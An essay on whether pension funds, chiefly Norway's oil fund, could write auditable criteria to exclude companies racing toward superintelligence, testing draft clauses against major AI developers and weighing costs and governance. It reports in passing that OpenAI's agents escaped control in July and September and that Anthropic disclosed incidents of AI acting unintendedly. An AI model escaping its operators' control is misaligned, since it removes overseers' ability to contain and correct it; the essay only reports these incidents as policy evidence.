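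An investor with an exclusion criterion should decide whether to exclude OpenAI before it lists. Anthropic could enter the Nasdaq-100 after only 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year. In one tobacco case, Norway's Council on Ethics and Norges Bank took about seven months to go from a recommendation to an announcement. A fund working at that speed could own a new developer long before deciding whether to exclude it.

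Industry codes would be little help in finding the companies that the criteria cover. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists code 7372, for packaged software, which also covers makers of accounting programs. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists code 7370, for computer services, although the company is best known for its rockets.

### The results

In the table, "caught" means that public evidence is enough to exclude the company under the clause, and "not caught" means that public evidence places the company outside the clause. Where the answer depends on something the company hasn't published, the table lists the missing fact. Clause A doesn't mention subsidiaries, but the entries are based on the assumption that a parent develops whatever its subsidiaries develop.

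| Company | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Cannot be determined: whether it aims beyond AGI | Cannot be determined: AI's share of its research | Cannot be determined: terms of outside testing |
| Microsoft | Cannot be determined: how wide a range of tasks it is aiming for | Cannot be determined: training compute and AI's share of its research | Cannot be determined: terms of outside testing |
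| Meta | Caught | Cannot be determined: AI's share of its research | Cannot be determined: terms of outside testing |
| Amazon | Cannot be determined: the aim of its own models | Cannot be determined: training compute and AI's share of its research | Cannot be determined: terms of outside testing |
| Nvidia | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Alibaba | Caught | Cannot be determined: training compute and AI's share of its research | Cannot be determined: terms of outside testing |
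| SpaceX (xAI's owner) | Cannot be determined: how capable it wants its models to become | Cannot be determined: AI's share of its research | Cannot be determined: terms of outside testing |
| OpenAI | Caught | Cannot be determined: AI's share of its research | Cannot be determined: whether it fixed the cause of July's escape |
| Anthropic | Cannot be determined: whether it aims to surpass people at nearly everything | Caught | Cannot be determined: whether it fixed the causes of its incidents |
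| Mistral | Not caught | Cannot be determined: training compute and AI's share of its research | Cannot be determined: terms of outside testing |

Clause A catches three companies whose chief executives have said they are working towards superintelligence. Meta calls its version "personal", but that describes who would get it and doesn't limit what it could do. Microsoft is harder to place because its "humanist superintelligence" is supposed to be limited, and an AI limited to medicine and energy wouldn't exceed people at essentially all tasks. OpenAI still aims to build superintelligence, though it has promised never to do so if that meant surrendering human control.

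Anthropic's stated purpose mentions only "advanced AI". In a 2024 essay, Amodei preferred the term "powerful AI" and described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is close to clause A's wording but not the same. Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was more direct when he resigned in September, writing that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether to treat his word as evidence of Anthropic's real aim. Mistral is outside the clause because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI. That is thin evidence, but nothing here contradicts it.

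Clause B's compute limit does little to distinguish among the richest developers. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Anthropic will pay SpaceX more than that every two days once all the capacity it has rented is available, so it has almost certainly trained a model above the limit. The result depends on the clause's other condition, the share of research that is automated, which Anthropic meets by one percentage point, based on ratings by its own models. OpenAI may well have automated just as much of its research, but it has announced an "automated research intern" without giving a percentage. The clause therefore applies to the company that published a figure, which gives executives at the others a reason not to publish one.

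Clause C excludes none of today's companies. OpenAI comes closest, because its agents escaped in July and September. To exclude it, an assessor would have to establish that the September agent used a weakness the July attack had already exposed. Anthropic's prospectus mentions recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI acting in unintended ways, Hindustan Times reports, and the same evidence would be needed about those incidents. The prospectus also warns that flaws in one model could pass into later models and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News, so even the company might not know whether a repair had worked.

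For the other seven developers, the table lists the terms on which outsiders tested their models. But even an assessor who had every contract couldn't fully clear these developers, because outsiders can't tell a successfully concealed incident from no incident.

The table treats Nvidia as a chip supplier, but Nvidia also trains some models. If training one of them took more than 10^26 operations, Nvidia would be in the same position as Amazon under clause B.

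### Control, stakes and supply

A parent company should be held responsible for a laboratory it controls. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so clause B treats DeepMind's training and research as Alphabet's. SpaceX has absorbed xAI, which has been called SpaceXAI since July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). xAI made up only a fifth of the combined value in the February deal. But the clause, like the tobacco rule, sets no minimum, so an investor who excluded the laboratory could not invest in SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses either. The exclusion might also extend to Tesla, because SpaceX is negotiating a merger with the car maker, according to a Financial Times report described by Parekh (2026) in *SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*.

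It isn't always obvious who controls a company. Through their own company, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold one share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Another special share lets a trust elect four of the seven directors. Neither share gives its holder any of the profits. An assessor who defined control as a majority of votes would say the founders control Anthropic, while one who defined it as the power to appoint most of the board would say the trust does.

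One possible solution is to follow the Norwegian coal rule, which applies to companies "themselves, or consolidated through the entities they control", in the Ministry of Finance's wording. An AI criterion could rely on the consolidated accounts that large companies already publish. These accounts combine the parent with the businesses it controls, and auditors check which businesses belong in them.

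Amazon and Google hold large financial stakes in Anthropic but no votes, the opposite of the founders' position. Amazon owns 14.7 per cent and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. None of the clauses would exclude either company for its stake, because neither controls Anthropic. Just before the IPO, Amazon's stake was worth about 5 per cent of Amazon's market value, so a pension saver with $1,000 of Amazon shares indirectly owned about $50 of Anthropic, even if the pension fund had excluded Anthropic.

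A drafter could attribute a developer's work to any company that owns at least 20 per cent of it. Microsoft owned 27 per cent of OpenAI in May, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s Massive $852 Billion IPO Ambition Turns Up the Heat* (2026), though later funding may have diluted this. If the stake is still at least 20 per cent, clause A would cover Microsoft through OpenAI, whatever "humanist superintelligence" means. It would not cover Amazon through its 14.7 per cent stake in Anthropic, but that stake would rise to 23.8 per cent if Amazon converted all its notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. The drafter would therefore have to say whether unconverted notes count. Amazon has chosen to keep a cap on its ownership, and Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports a similar cap of 14.99 per cent for Google.

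A rule that counted any stake would be simple but far too broad. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia $30 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, those commitments would equal roughly 6 per cent and 3.5 per cent of the company. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia also bought Anthropic shares in the private sale that accompanied its IPO.

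A cloud contract ties a company less closely to its customer's success than a stake does, because the company gets a fee however well the customer's models do. But the customer depends more directly on the contract, because it couldn't train its models without computers. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within 12 months. None of the clauses counts supplying this computing against a company. Clause B applies to the company that does the training, which is the customer. A supplier might "contribute" to loss of control under clause C, but only through its own failures of the kinds listed there.

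Extending the clauses to cloud contracts would make evidence harder to find. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the blogger capefearadvisors points out that Google's and Amazon's filings include their deals with Anthropic, its two largest, only within larger totals, while SpaceX's prospectus names its smaller contract with Anthropic and gives the monthly price. Anthropic's prospectus now provides some of the missing figures, but OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus.

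Chip suppliers can be one step further from the developer. For example, Nvidia supplies the chips in computers that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, and Nvidia may not know what the chips are used for.

### Adding "key components"

If clause B used the wording of the Norwegian weapons rule, it would exclude companies that "train, or produce key components for," a model above the compute limit whose developer also meets the research condition. Only Anthropic meets both conditions on public evidence, so whether a supplier is excluded depends on what it provides to Anthropic.

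Anthropic has several chip suppliers. Its agreement with Amazon secures up to five gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Broadcom will supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The table assumes that Anthropic trains its largest models partly on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, but the contracts alone don't prove this.

| Company | Clause B as drafted | If AI chips are key components | If rented computing counts too |
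|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
| Amazon | Cannot be determined | Caught | Caught |
| Alphabet | Cannot be determined | Caught | Caught |
| SpaceX | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Caught |
| Microsoft | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined: whether Anthropic trains on its computers |

Two words would thus catch Nvidia, and settle the cases of Amazon and Alphabet without any information about their own research. SpaceX buys the chips from Nvidia, so its result wouldn't change unless the rule also covered rented computing. The amended clause would also catch Broadcom, and perhaps the factories that make the chips. An investor would lose much of the technology sector, and the next section covers the cost.

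Whether an AI chip is a "key component" is debatable. Training requires it, but unlike the parts of a nuclear weapon, it isn't tailored to the forbidden product. A university can use the same chip to study proteins. If the drafter adopted the wording the Mestad Committee proposed for submarines and covered only products "which can only be used" for the forbidden purpose, every company in the table would have the same result as in the first column.

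The suppliers' status would also depend on a number they don't control. If Anthropic's published share fell from 26 to 24 per cent next quarter, clause B would no longer cover Nvidia, even if Nvidia had changed nothing about its chips.

### Could companies avoid the clauses?

A company could avoid clause A almost completely by renaming its goal, as it could with any rule that relies on its own words. Clause B applies whatever the company calls its goal, although a company could change the share by relabeling some AI research as product engineering. Under clause C, a company might call an escape a "test anomaly", but that wouldn't change what the logs recorded or who the victim was.

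Moving the work to an affiliate is a more serious threat, because lawyers can thoroughly separate profits from votes, as they did with Anthropic's share classes. If Meta moved its laboratory to a new company and kept 90 per cent of the profits but only 40 per cent of the votes, Clause B would cover the laboratory only if an assessor decided that 40 per cent amounted to control. Clause A doesn't mention controlled entities, so even if Meta kept every vote, it could claim that it no longer developed anything. Clause C has the same gap, though a parent that paid for the laboratory and knew about its failures might still "contribute".

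A company can also lower its share of AI-led research by outsourcing. If AI leads 30,000 of the company's 100,000 hours of AI research, the share is 30 per cent. If the company paid a contractor to take over 10,000 of those AI-led hours, AI would lead 20,000 of the remaining 90,000, or 22 per cent. The company would then pass clause B while still paying for the same research.

A developer could avoid only clause B by splitting its training. If it planned a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations, it could train two models with 9 × 10^25 each, one for mathematics and software and one for everything else, and sell them as one product that passes each question to the right model. The pair might be worse than the single large model, but perhaps not by much. Moving the computers abroad wouldn't help the developer avoid any of the clauses, since none names a country. But an assessor could have less evidence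 for clause C, because a developer that left California for a country without incident reporting would have to disclose less.

### Scoring the clauses

The table shows how each clause scores on the five characteristics of a suitable criterion. A clause gets 2 if it has the characteristic, 1 if it partly has it and 0 if it doesn't. The scores are judgements, and another assessor could easily differ by a point on several of them.

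| Characteristic | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutrality | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Understandability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Clause A is relevant because it covers what the investor objects to, but it leaves out subsidiaries and doesn't settle whose statements count. Assessors would agree about OpenAI but not about Microsoft. The clause isn't neutral, because companies write the evidence used to judge them. Clause B covers large models combined with automated research, which many people consider the most dangerous precursor of superintelligence. It scores zero for reliability because two outsiders estimating AI's share of Alphabet's research could get almost any answer. Clause C loses a point for relevance because it doesn't help an investor who also objects to careful development.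 It isn't neutral, because it favours companies that hide their incidents, and assessors would often disagree about what counts as fixing the cause of an incident.

Under the accountants' standard, a criterion needs all five characteristics, so a good total can't make up for a zero. None of the clauses would be suitable as drafted. The totals only help in choosing which clause to repair, and an investor who objects solely to carelessness might still prefer to work on clause C.

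### Clause B, revised

The revision borrows the coal rule's use of consolidated accounts, the state registers of frontier developers and the idea of an accountant's report.

> Revised clause B (illustration): The fund shall exclude a company if, in its last financial year, the company and the entities it consolidates in its accounts (1) trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting synthetic data and adding together models they offer as one product; and (2) used AI to lead at least 25 per cent of the AI research they carried out or paid for, measured in the hours people would have needed. AI leads a task if it plans the task and does most of it. A company that has registered anywhere as a large frontier developer meets both conditions unless, within 90 days of a request, it publishes an independent accountant's report showing that it does not.

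Suppose Alphabet registers in New York in January 2027 and an investor writes to it on 1 March. The investor keeps its shares if Alphabet publishes a report by 30 May that puts AI's share of its research at 22 per cent, and sells them if there is no report by then. The assessor no longer has to guess what happens inside Google DeepMind, and the same procedure would settle the case of any other registered developer. Anthropic would no longer be worse off than silent companies for having published a figure. It could also commission its own report, which might give a lower share than its models did.

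The new wording closes several of the gaps described above. The paid contractor's hours count, the two half-sized models count as one, and a subsidiary belongs to whichever company consolidates it. On the same scale, completeness and neutrality rise to 2, but reliability rises only to 1 because someone must still estimate how long people would have taken to do the work that AI did, and two competent accountants might arrive at 22 and 28 per cent.

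Relevance falls to 1, because the investor could now exclude a company for failing to hire an accountant, without any evidence that AI leads its research. The Council on Ethics doesn't go that far when a company fails to reply. The revised clause is also several times longer than clause A, and few pension savers would read it to the end. Alibaba might never need to register in an American state, so an assessor would have to estimate again. The clause doesn't cover minority stakes, so Amazon could keep its share of Anthropic.

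The revision's most serious drawback is delay. Clause B as first drafted applies as soon as a company meets both conditions. Under the revision, a developer that first met them in January 2027 would report on that year after it ended, and an investor might not have the accountant's figure until spring 2028. If AI's share of research keeps rising as quickly as it did at Anthropic in 2026, that would be far too late.

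## Would large investors adopt and apply such a criterion?

Even a faster and simpler draft would have no effect until an investor adopted it, and no large fund is known to exclude companies for developing advanced AI. Savers can already buy funds that leave out the biggest American technology companies, but those funds exist to reduce dependence on a few shares. They also exclude Apple, which few people think is racing to build superintelligence. An early proposal on an online forum was for a share index without AGI developers, but an index provider would first need a rule much like the drafts above.

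Norway's fund addresses AI through discussions with companies. In August 2023 its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), published its view of responsible AI. NBIM wants boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and companies to explain their systems and manage the risks under human oversight. A company could meet these expectations while building superintelligence as fast as it can.

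The fund also votes on shareholder proposals. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, it supported an American trade union federation's proposal for a report on Apple's use of AI. The proposal failed, with over a third of the votes in favor. In December 2025, the fund backed a proposal at Microsoft for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. Neither proposal called for a change in what the company builds.

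NBIM's *Ansvarlig forvaltning 2025* also reports 58 divestments for financial risk in 2025 and 14 reversals of earlier divestments. NBIM could drop an AI developer this way if its managers thought lawsuits or accidents made the shares a bad investment. But that would be a judgement about the fund's returns, which outsiders can't check against an ethical criterion.

### From Caterpillar to the suspension

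The Caterpillar exclusion led to the suspension of the whole system. *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral* (Tjøtta, 2026) summarises the case. Caterpillar sold its D9 bulldozers to the American government, which passed them on to Israel's military. The bulldozers left the factory as civilian machines, and others added the armour and weapons in Israel. Caterpillar told the Council on Ethics that it had no contract with Israel and found it hard to keep track of its products after delivery.

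The Council agreed that it is hard to hold a company responsible for what customers do with generic products. It still recommended excluding Caterpillar because the company knew where the bulldozers were going and because the Council had no doubt that Israel used many of them to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully.

The fund's Israeli investments had become an election issue by the time Norges Bank decided. In August 2025 the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained warplanes used in Gaza (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*). The leader of the Socialist Left Party said she would not negotiate a budget with the governing Labour Party until the fund had divested from several companies. On 25 August the fund announced that it was divesting from five Israeli companies and Caterpillar.

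US Senator Lindsey Graham immediately called the decision "bullshit", and leading Republicans wanted visa restrictions on the fund's managers and punitive tariffs on Norway. MyJoyOnline reports that the fund has over half of its assets in the United States. The Norwegian government has denied that fear of upsetting the Americans was its reason for what followed.

The reason that finance minister Stoltenberg gave was the fund's technology shares. The Council had announced that it would look at large technology companies, which also supply Israel's military. Stoltenberg told the Financial Times that he wanted to avoid a forced sale of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Förslaget*. He argued that leaving some of the world's largest companies would conflict with the fund's purpose of being a broad global index fund, as Tollersrud (2026) reports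 in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*

Parliament voted for the suspension on 4 November 2025, with Labour relying on the right-wing opposition. Six months earlier, the finance ministry had rejected the proposal to allow investment in makers of nuclear components, and a deputy minister had said that Norway shouldn't change its ethical criteria ad hoc, according to Forbes' *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine*.

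Tjøtta, an economist at the University of Bergen and a critic of the Council, thinks Stoltenberg was right to worry. He writes that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta all supply Israel's military, directly or through others, and probably know it. If the Council followed its own reasoning, it would have to recommend excluding them too. So the government suspended the rules because the Council might apply them consistently.

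The more auditable a criterion on superintelligence is, the less room officials have to spare a large company, and frontier AI developers include some of the largest companies in the world. A government that wants such a criterion to last should first test it on its fund's biggest holdings and decide whether it would accept the result.

### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

The government appointed a committee of nine, chaired by former Norges Bank governor Svein Gjedrem, to review the rules. In the committee's mandate, the government cited growing rivalry between great powers and warned that a fund without the world's largest companies would find it harder to remain a global index fund. While the committee worked, the bank's current governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said the fund faced conflicting expectations at home and abroad, as Reuters reported in *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting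 ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026).

The committee delivered its report, *En ansvarlig, finansiell forvaltning* ("Responsible Financial Management"), on 15 October 2026, according to its official page, Regjeringen's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). One committee member teaches at the Norwegian School of Economics, and the school's summary, NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), describes the main proposals:

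- The Council on Ethics would stay independent and keep assessing the risk of serious ethical breaches, but would no longer recommend what to do about them.
- Norges Bank would choose the measure. As a general rule it would try to influence the company first, and exclude it only if that failed.
- The fund could invest in makers of nuclear weapons based in a nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is allied with Norway.
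- Norges Bank would plan and rehearse for conflicts that suddenly escalate into war.

Blueconomy's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano pronto a investire nelle armi nucleari degli alleati* adds that the committee would drop the criterion on weapons sold to states that use them unlawfully. This conflicts with Sky News Arabia's account, in which only the nuclear rule changes. Neither outlet mentions a criterion for AI.

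Sources also differ on what the public would learn. NHH reports that the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them should stay public, whereas Tollersrud writes that the Council's advice to the bank's board would stay unpublished. Both can be true if the bank publishes its own explanation and keeps the Council's assessment confidential. But then outsiders couldn't compare the decision with the evidence, so they couldn't check whether the fund treats two AI developers alike.

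The engagement rule would also make exclusion slow. Suppose the Council reports in January that a developer restarted a training run after an escape without fixing the cause. Norges Bank writes to the company, meets its management, votes against directors in May and waits for the next annual report to see whether anything has improved. More than a year could pass before it considers exclusion. Unlike a mining company, which would probably still be running the same mine, the developer may have released several new models by then.

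The nuclear exemption is discouraging for supporters of a product rule on superintelligence. Exclusion under the old rule depended only on what a company made, but under the new one it would also depend on where the company is based, so two companies making the same warhead component could be treated differently. The committee argues that Norway depends on NATO's nuclear deterrent. A future government could easily make a similar argument about American AI, and an exemption for allied countries would then spare Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft while excluding Alibaba.

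Stoltenberg also calls it a paradox that Norway buys frigates from BAE Systems but forbids its fund to own shares in the company. Norwegian ministries buy software from Microsoft, so the same objection would apply to excluding AI developers. The Graver Committee had already answered this objection in 2003. A buyer of frigates wants to defend the country, whereas a shareholder wants to make money from the arms maker, which the committee thought gave the shareholder a special responsibility. Tjøtta isn't persuaded, because the law punishes people who buy stolen goods as well as those who help steal them.

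### Reactions to the report

The most damaging criticism came from the Council's own chairman, Svein Richard Brandtzæg. He wrote in October that the proposals meant a "dramatic weakening of the fund's ethical compass" (translated), according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). He credits the existing model with making decisions consistent and keeping politics out of them. He will stay until the government decides and resign if it adopts the proposals. Cecilie Hellestveit had already left the Council over the suspension.

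Most of the other criticism concerned nuclear weapons. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026), the Norwegian Red Cross called the proposal a life-threatening signal, and a Green politician called it a "complete ethical collapse" (translated). Centre-right parties welcomed the proposal as consistent with Norway's defence policy.

Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the Financial Times, made the objection that matters most for AI. According to Tollersrud, he thinks weakening the Council invites political interests in Norway and abroad to put more pressure on the Norwegian authorities. A minister can tell an angry senator that an independent council applied a published rule. If the bank chooses freely among several measures, the senator can reasonably ask why it didn't choose a milder one. Excluding Alphabet or Meta would test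 the authorities' ability to resist such pressure far more severely than excluding Caterpillar did.

The government has announced a public consultation and expects to present its own proposals in spring 2027, according to Blueconomy. Parliament then has to vote on them. LO's *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet* reports that Stoltenberg has told LO, Norway's largest trade union federation, that the new framework will build on the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Neither was written to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. Norway is therefore very unlikely to adopt a superintelligence criterion in this round, and supporters would do better to ask for a few sentences on AI in the background papers, which the Council could cite later.

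### What exclusion would cost

Norges Bank has estimated for years how its ethical exclusions affect returns. Their combined effect has been a few hundredths of a percentage point a year. Such figures are of very little use for estimating the cost of excluding AI developers, though supporters of a new exclusion often cite them as evidence that ethical exclusions cost little.

The cost of exclusion is the share of the portfolio that the excluded companies would have made up, multiplied by how much they outperform the rest. If they would have been 3 per cent of the portfolio and they beat the rest by one percentage point in a year, the investor loses 0.03 percentage points of return. Tobacco companies, coal companies and arms makers are a small part of the world's stock markets, so the fund could exclude over a hundred of them with little effect on its returns.

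The fund's ten largest holdings, mostly American technology companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Amazon, make up more than 20 per cent of its share portfolio, according to MyJoyOnline. If those ten returned five percentage points more than the rest of the portfolio in a year, a fund without them would earn a percentage point less. The table assumes a share portfolio of 15 trillion kroner.

| Weight of the excluded companies | If they beat the rest by 5 points in a year | If they trail the rest by 5 points in a year |
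|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | Lose 15 billion kroner | Gain 15 billion kroner |
| 8 per cent | Lose 60 billion kroner | Gain 60 billion kroner |
| 20 per cent | Lose 150 billion kroner | Gain 150 billion kroner |

Of the drafts tested earlier, clause A caught only two listed companies, Meta and Alibaba, so its cost would be near the top of the table. Adding "key components" to clause B would put its cost much closer to the bottom, because it would exclude Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet and Broadcom.

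Norges Bank has estimated the cost of excluding a similar group of companies. According to Dagens PS, the fund would have earned 533 billion kroner less from 2012 to 2025 if it had excluded Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all now train their own AI models. The loss would have been about 2.5 per cent of the fund, which was worth 21,300 billion kroner when the finance ministry published its 2026 white paper. European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* reports that the managers' own investment choices have added between 400 and 600 billion kroner, about as much as excluding the four companies would have cost.

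But these companies did extraordinarily well from 2012 to 2025, and the estimate is not a forecast. If share prices already reflect what investors know, there is no reason to expect the four to beat the market from now on. An investor that excludes them can be fairly sure that its results will differ more from other investors' results. If AI makes its owners very rich, a fund that excluded the developers will miss much of the gain. If the developers' shares halve while all others stay flat, a fund that held 20 per cent of its shares in them loses 10 per cent, and the excluding fund loses nothing.

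A pension fund spreads its money across thousands of holdings partly to avoid bets of this size. Stoltenberg makes a similar point when he says that concentration makes individual decisions far more consequential than they used to be. He is right, but keeping the shares is also a larger bet than it used to be.

Norwegians may be willing to give up some of their oil fund's returns. Norsk Folkehjelp's *Appell oljefondsmelding Til hvilken pris*, a campaign speech, cites a poll in which 73 per cent preferred the fund to earn a little less if this helped to avoid human rights abuses. The poll didn't cover AI, and people may disagree about whether 533 billion kroner, nearly 100,000 for every inhabitant, counts as only a little less.

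### Keeping the shares or leaving

The usual argument for engagement is that a company has no reason to listen to someone who doesn't own it. Ødegaard (2025) calls an investor who isn't an owner "irrelevant" (translated) to the company in *Ansvarlig forvaltning*, his lecture slides on the fund. On this view, if Norway sold its shares in a careless developer, someone who cares less about safety would buy them, and the developer would carry on with one fewer critic at its annual meeting.

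This argument is convincing for an ordinary company, but at several frontier developers the outside shareholders can't win a vote. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, Anthropic's founders control a majority at their company on most matters, and Alphabet's two founders have about half of the votes there. The fund, which owns a small part of each large company, can embarrass the founders and perhaps persuade them, but it can't outvote them. Engagement is more likely to work at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, where no founder has that kind of control.

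Engagement also works better when the company has something to lose. Tollersrud writes that a place on the fund's observation list or exclusion list can be a great burden for a company. A fund that could exclude a developer next year can therefore ask for independent testing and expect an answer. During the suspension, Norges Bank has had to ask without that threat. An investor could restore the threat by publishing a deadline. For example, it could say that it will exclude a company that does not accept independent testing within 12 months.

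Bostrom goes further and argues that broad investment in AGI developers could be good in itself. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that companies build AGI under government rules and open their shares to investors worldwide, with protection against government seizure. People in many countries would then share in the profits and have some say in how the company behaves. He thinks this would be more inclusive and easier to arrange quickly than a secret national project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

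The argument has some force for Norway, which has a small population and no frontier developer. If AI took over most work, the fund's shares might be one of the few ways for Norwegians to get part of the income, and excluding the developers would give that up. If superintelligence killed everyone, the fund's returns wouldn't matter, so a purely financial investor has little reason to hedge against that outcome.

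But Bostrom assumes that someone will build AGI and asks who should own it. Someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence could draw the opposite conclusion. If a quarter of Norway's public spending comes from a fund that depends on AI shares, Norwegian voters and ministers have a strong reason to oppose any treaty that would stop the technology. The suspension is some evidence for this worry, since a government changed its ethical rules partly to protect its technology holdings.

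Exclusion may also have more financial effect on AI developers than on most companies. Stoltenberg's point about arms makers, that the fund mostly buys existing shares, also applies to Meta. But Anthropic raised new money when it listed in November, and OpenAI plans to do the same in 2027. Developers and their suppliers also borrow by issuing bonds. An investor that refuses to buy newly issued shares and bonds withholds money from the developer itself, though a popular developer will easily find other buyers.

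Many supporters of exclusion want to avoid complicity, whatever the financial effect. The Graver Committee compared a shareholder to someone who holds the door open for a bank robber. The person at the door is complicit even if the robber could have opened it himself. By this reasoning, an investor who believes that a company is endangering everyone shouldn't profit from it, even if selling the shares doesn't slow the company down. The Quaker organisation Kvekerhjelp and the Christian youth organisation KFUK-KFUM made a similar argument to the Gjedrem committee in *Innspill til utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond* (2026), writing that their international communities have decided that their own money must not support violations of international law.

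Tjøtta objects that the robbery in the comparison has already happened, whereas the fund excludes companies for wrongs it only expects. The objection is even stronger for superintelligence, because nobody has ever committed that wrong. The comparison also assumes that everyone recognises a robbery, but many people expect the work of these AI developers to be beneficial.

A smaller investor could act on the norm more easily than Norway can. A church pension fund that excluded Alphabet would give up the same percentage of its return as a large fund with the same portfolio, but no senator would threaten its country with tariffs. But it would have to do more of its own research. According to Regjeringen, many other investors followed the Norwegian fund's decisions and recommendations, so they could use the Council's investigations without paying for them. No comparable exclusion list exists for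 AI developers, so the first investor to publish a well-documented one, even a small investor, would be doing research that others could use.

### A jury that gives no reasons

Tjøtta wants to abolish the criteria. In a working paper from August 2026, he proposes that Norges Bank suggest companies for exclusion and that a new jury of 12 people, drawn by lot from the Norwegian population, decide each case. At least ten jurors would have to vote for exclusion. The vote would be secret, and the jury would give no reasons.

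Tjøtta's argument comes from Adam Smith, who thought that people recognise right and wrong through feelings they develop by living together, and that nobody can fully write these feelings down as rules. For example, a child learns from his father's stern voice, rather than from moral philosophy, not to take his brother's toys. Tjøtta sees the fund's guidelines as an example of casuistry, the practice of judging new cases by comparing them with settled ones. Blaise Pascal mocked the Jesuits for using casuistry to justify almost anything.

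Tjøtta uses the coal rule as an example of what goes wrong when ethics becomes a list of conditions. In 2016 Norges Bank excluded about 50 companies on the basis of a six-page document, an average of 17 words per company. The bank had written to all of them, and five had answered. One of the excluded companies was Exxaro, a South African mining company. The rule took no account of Exxaro's purpose, which was to give black South Africans a share in an industry from which apartheid had shut them out. Tjøtta compares the process to giving an AI the criteria and asking it for a list of companies.

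He means this as a criticism, but a criterion is auditable when anyone can repeat the procedure and get the same result. It matters more whether the people who wrote the coal rule had considered cases like Exxaro. If they had, and still decided that coal mattered more, applying the rule in 17 words was efficient. If they hadn't, the rule was incomplete, and a longer document for each company wouldn't have helped unless the bank had the power to make an exception.

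A jury would avoid several of the problems with the draft clauses. It wouldn't need a definition of superintelligence, and a company couldn't escape by renaming its laboratory or splitting a training run in two. The public might also accept its decision more easily, because ordinary people would have made it. Tjøtta expects the expense of convincing a jury would lead the bank to bring fewer cases and prepare them much better, which he considers an advantage.

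The difficulty is that two juries could disagree about the same company. The table shows how often they would, and how often a jury would exclude a company, at different levels of support in the population. It assumes that the jurors vote independently, although in practice they would talk to one another first.

| Share of Norwegians who would vote to exclude | Chance that a jury excludes | Chance that two juries disagree |
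|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 25 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 56 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 89 per cent | 20 per cent |

If 80 per cent of Norwegians wanted to exclude frontier developers, whether each company was excluded would be close to a coin toss. One jury might exclude Alphabet and the next might keep Microsoft despite similar conduct. Neither company could find out why, so the excluded one wouldn't know what to change to get back in. Other investors would learn only the result.

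Still, Tjøtta is right that experts have no special authority on whether it is wrong to own a company that is trying to build superintelligence. That is a moral question, separate from whether a particular company meets a written condition. An investor could ask a jury of its members, once, whether they object to all development of superintelligence or only to careless development. Assessors could then write a criterion to match the answer and apply it to every company alike. A church fund or a union pension scheme could try this without waiting for Norway's parliament.
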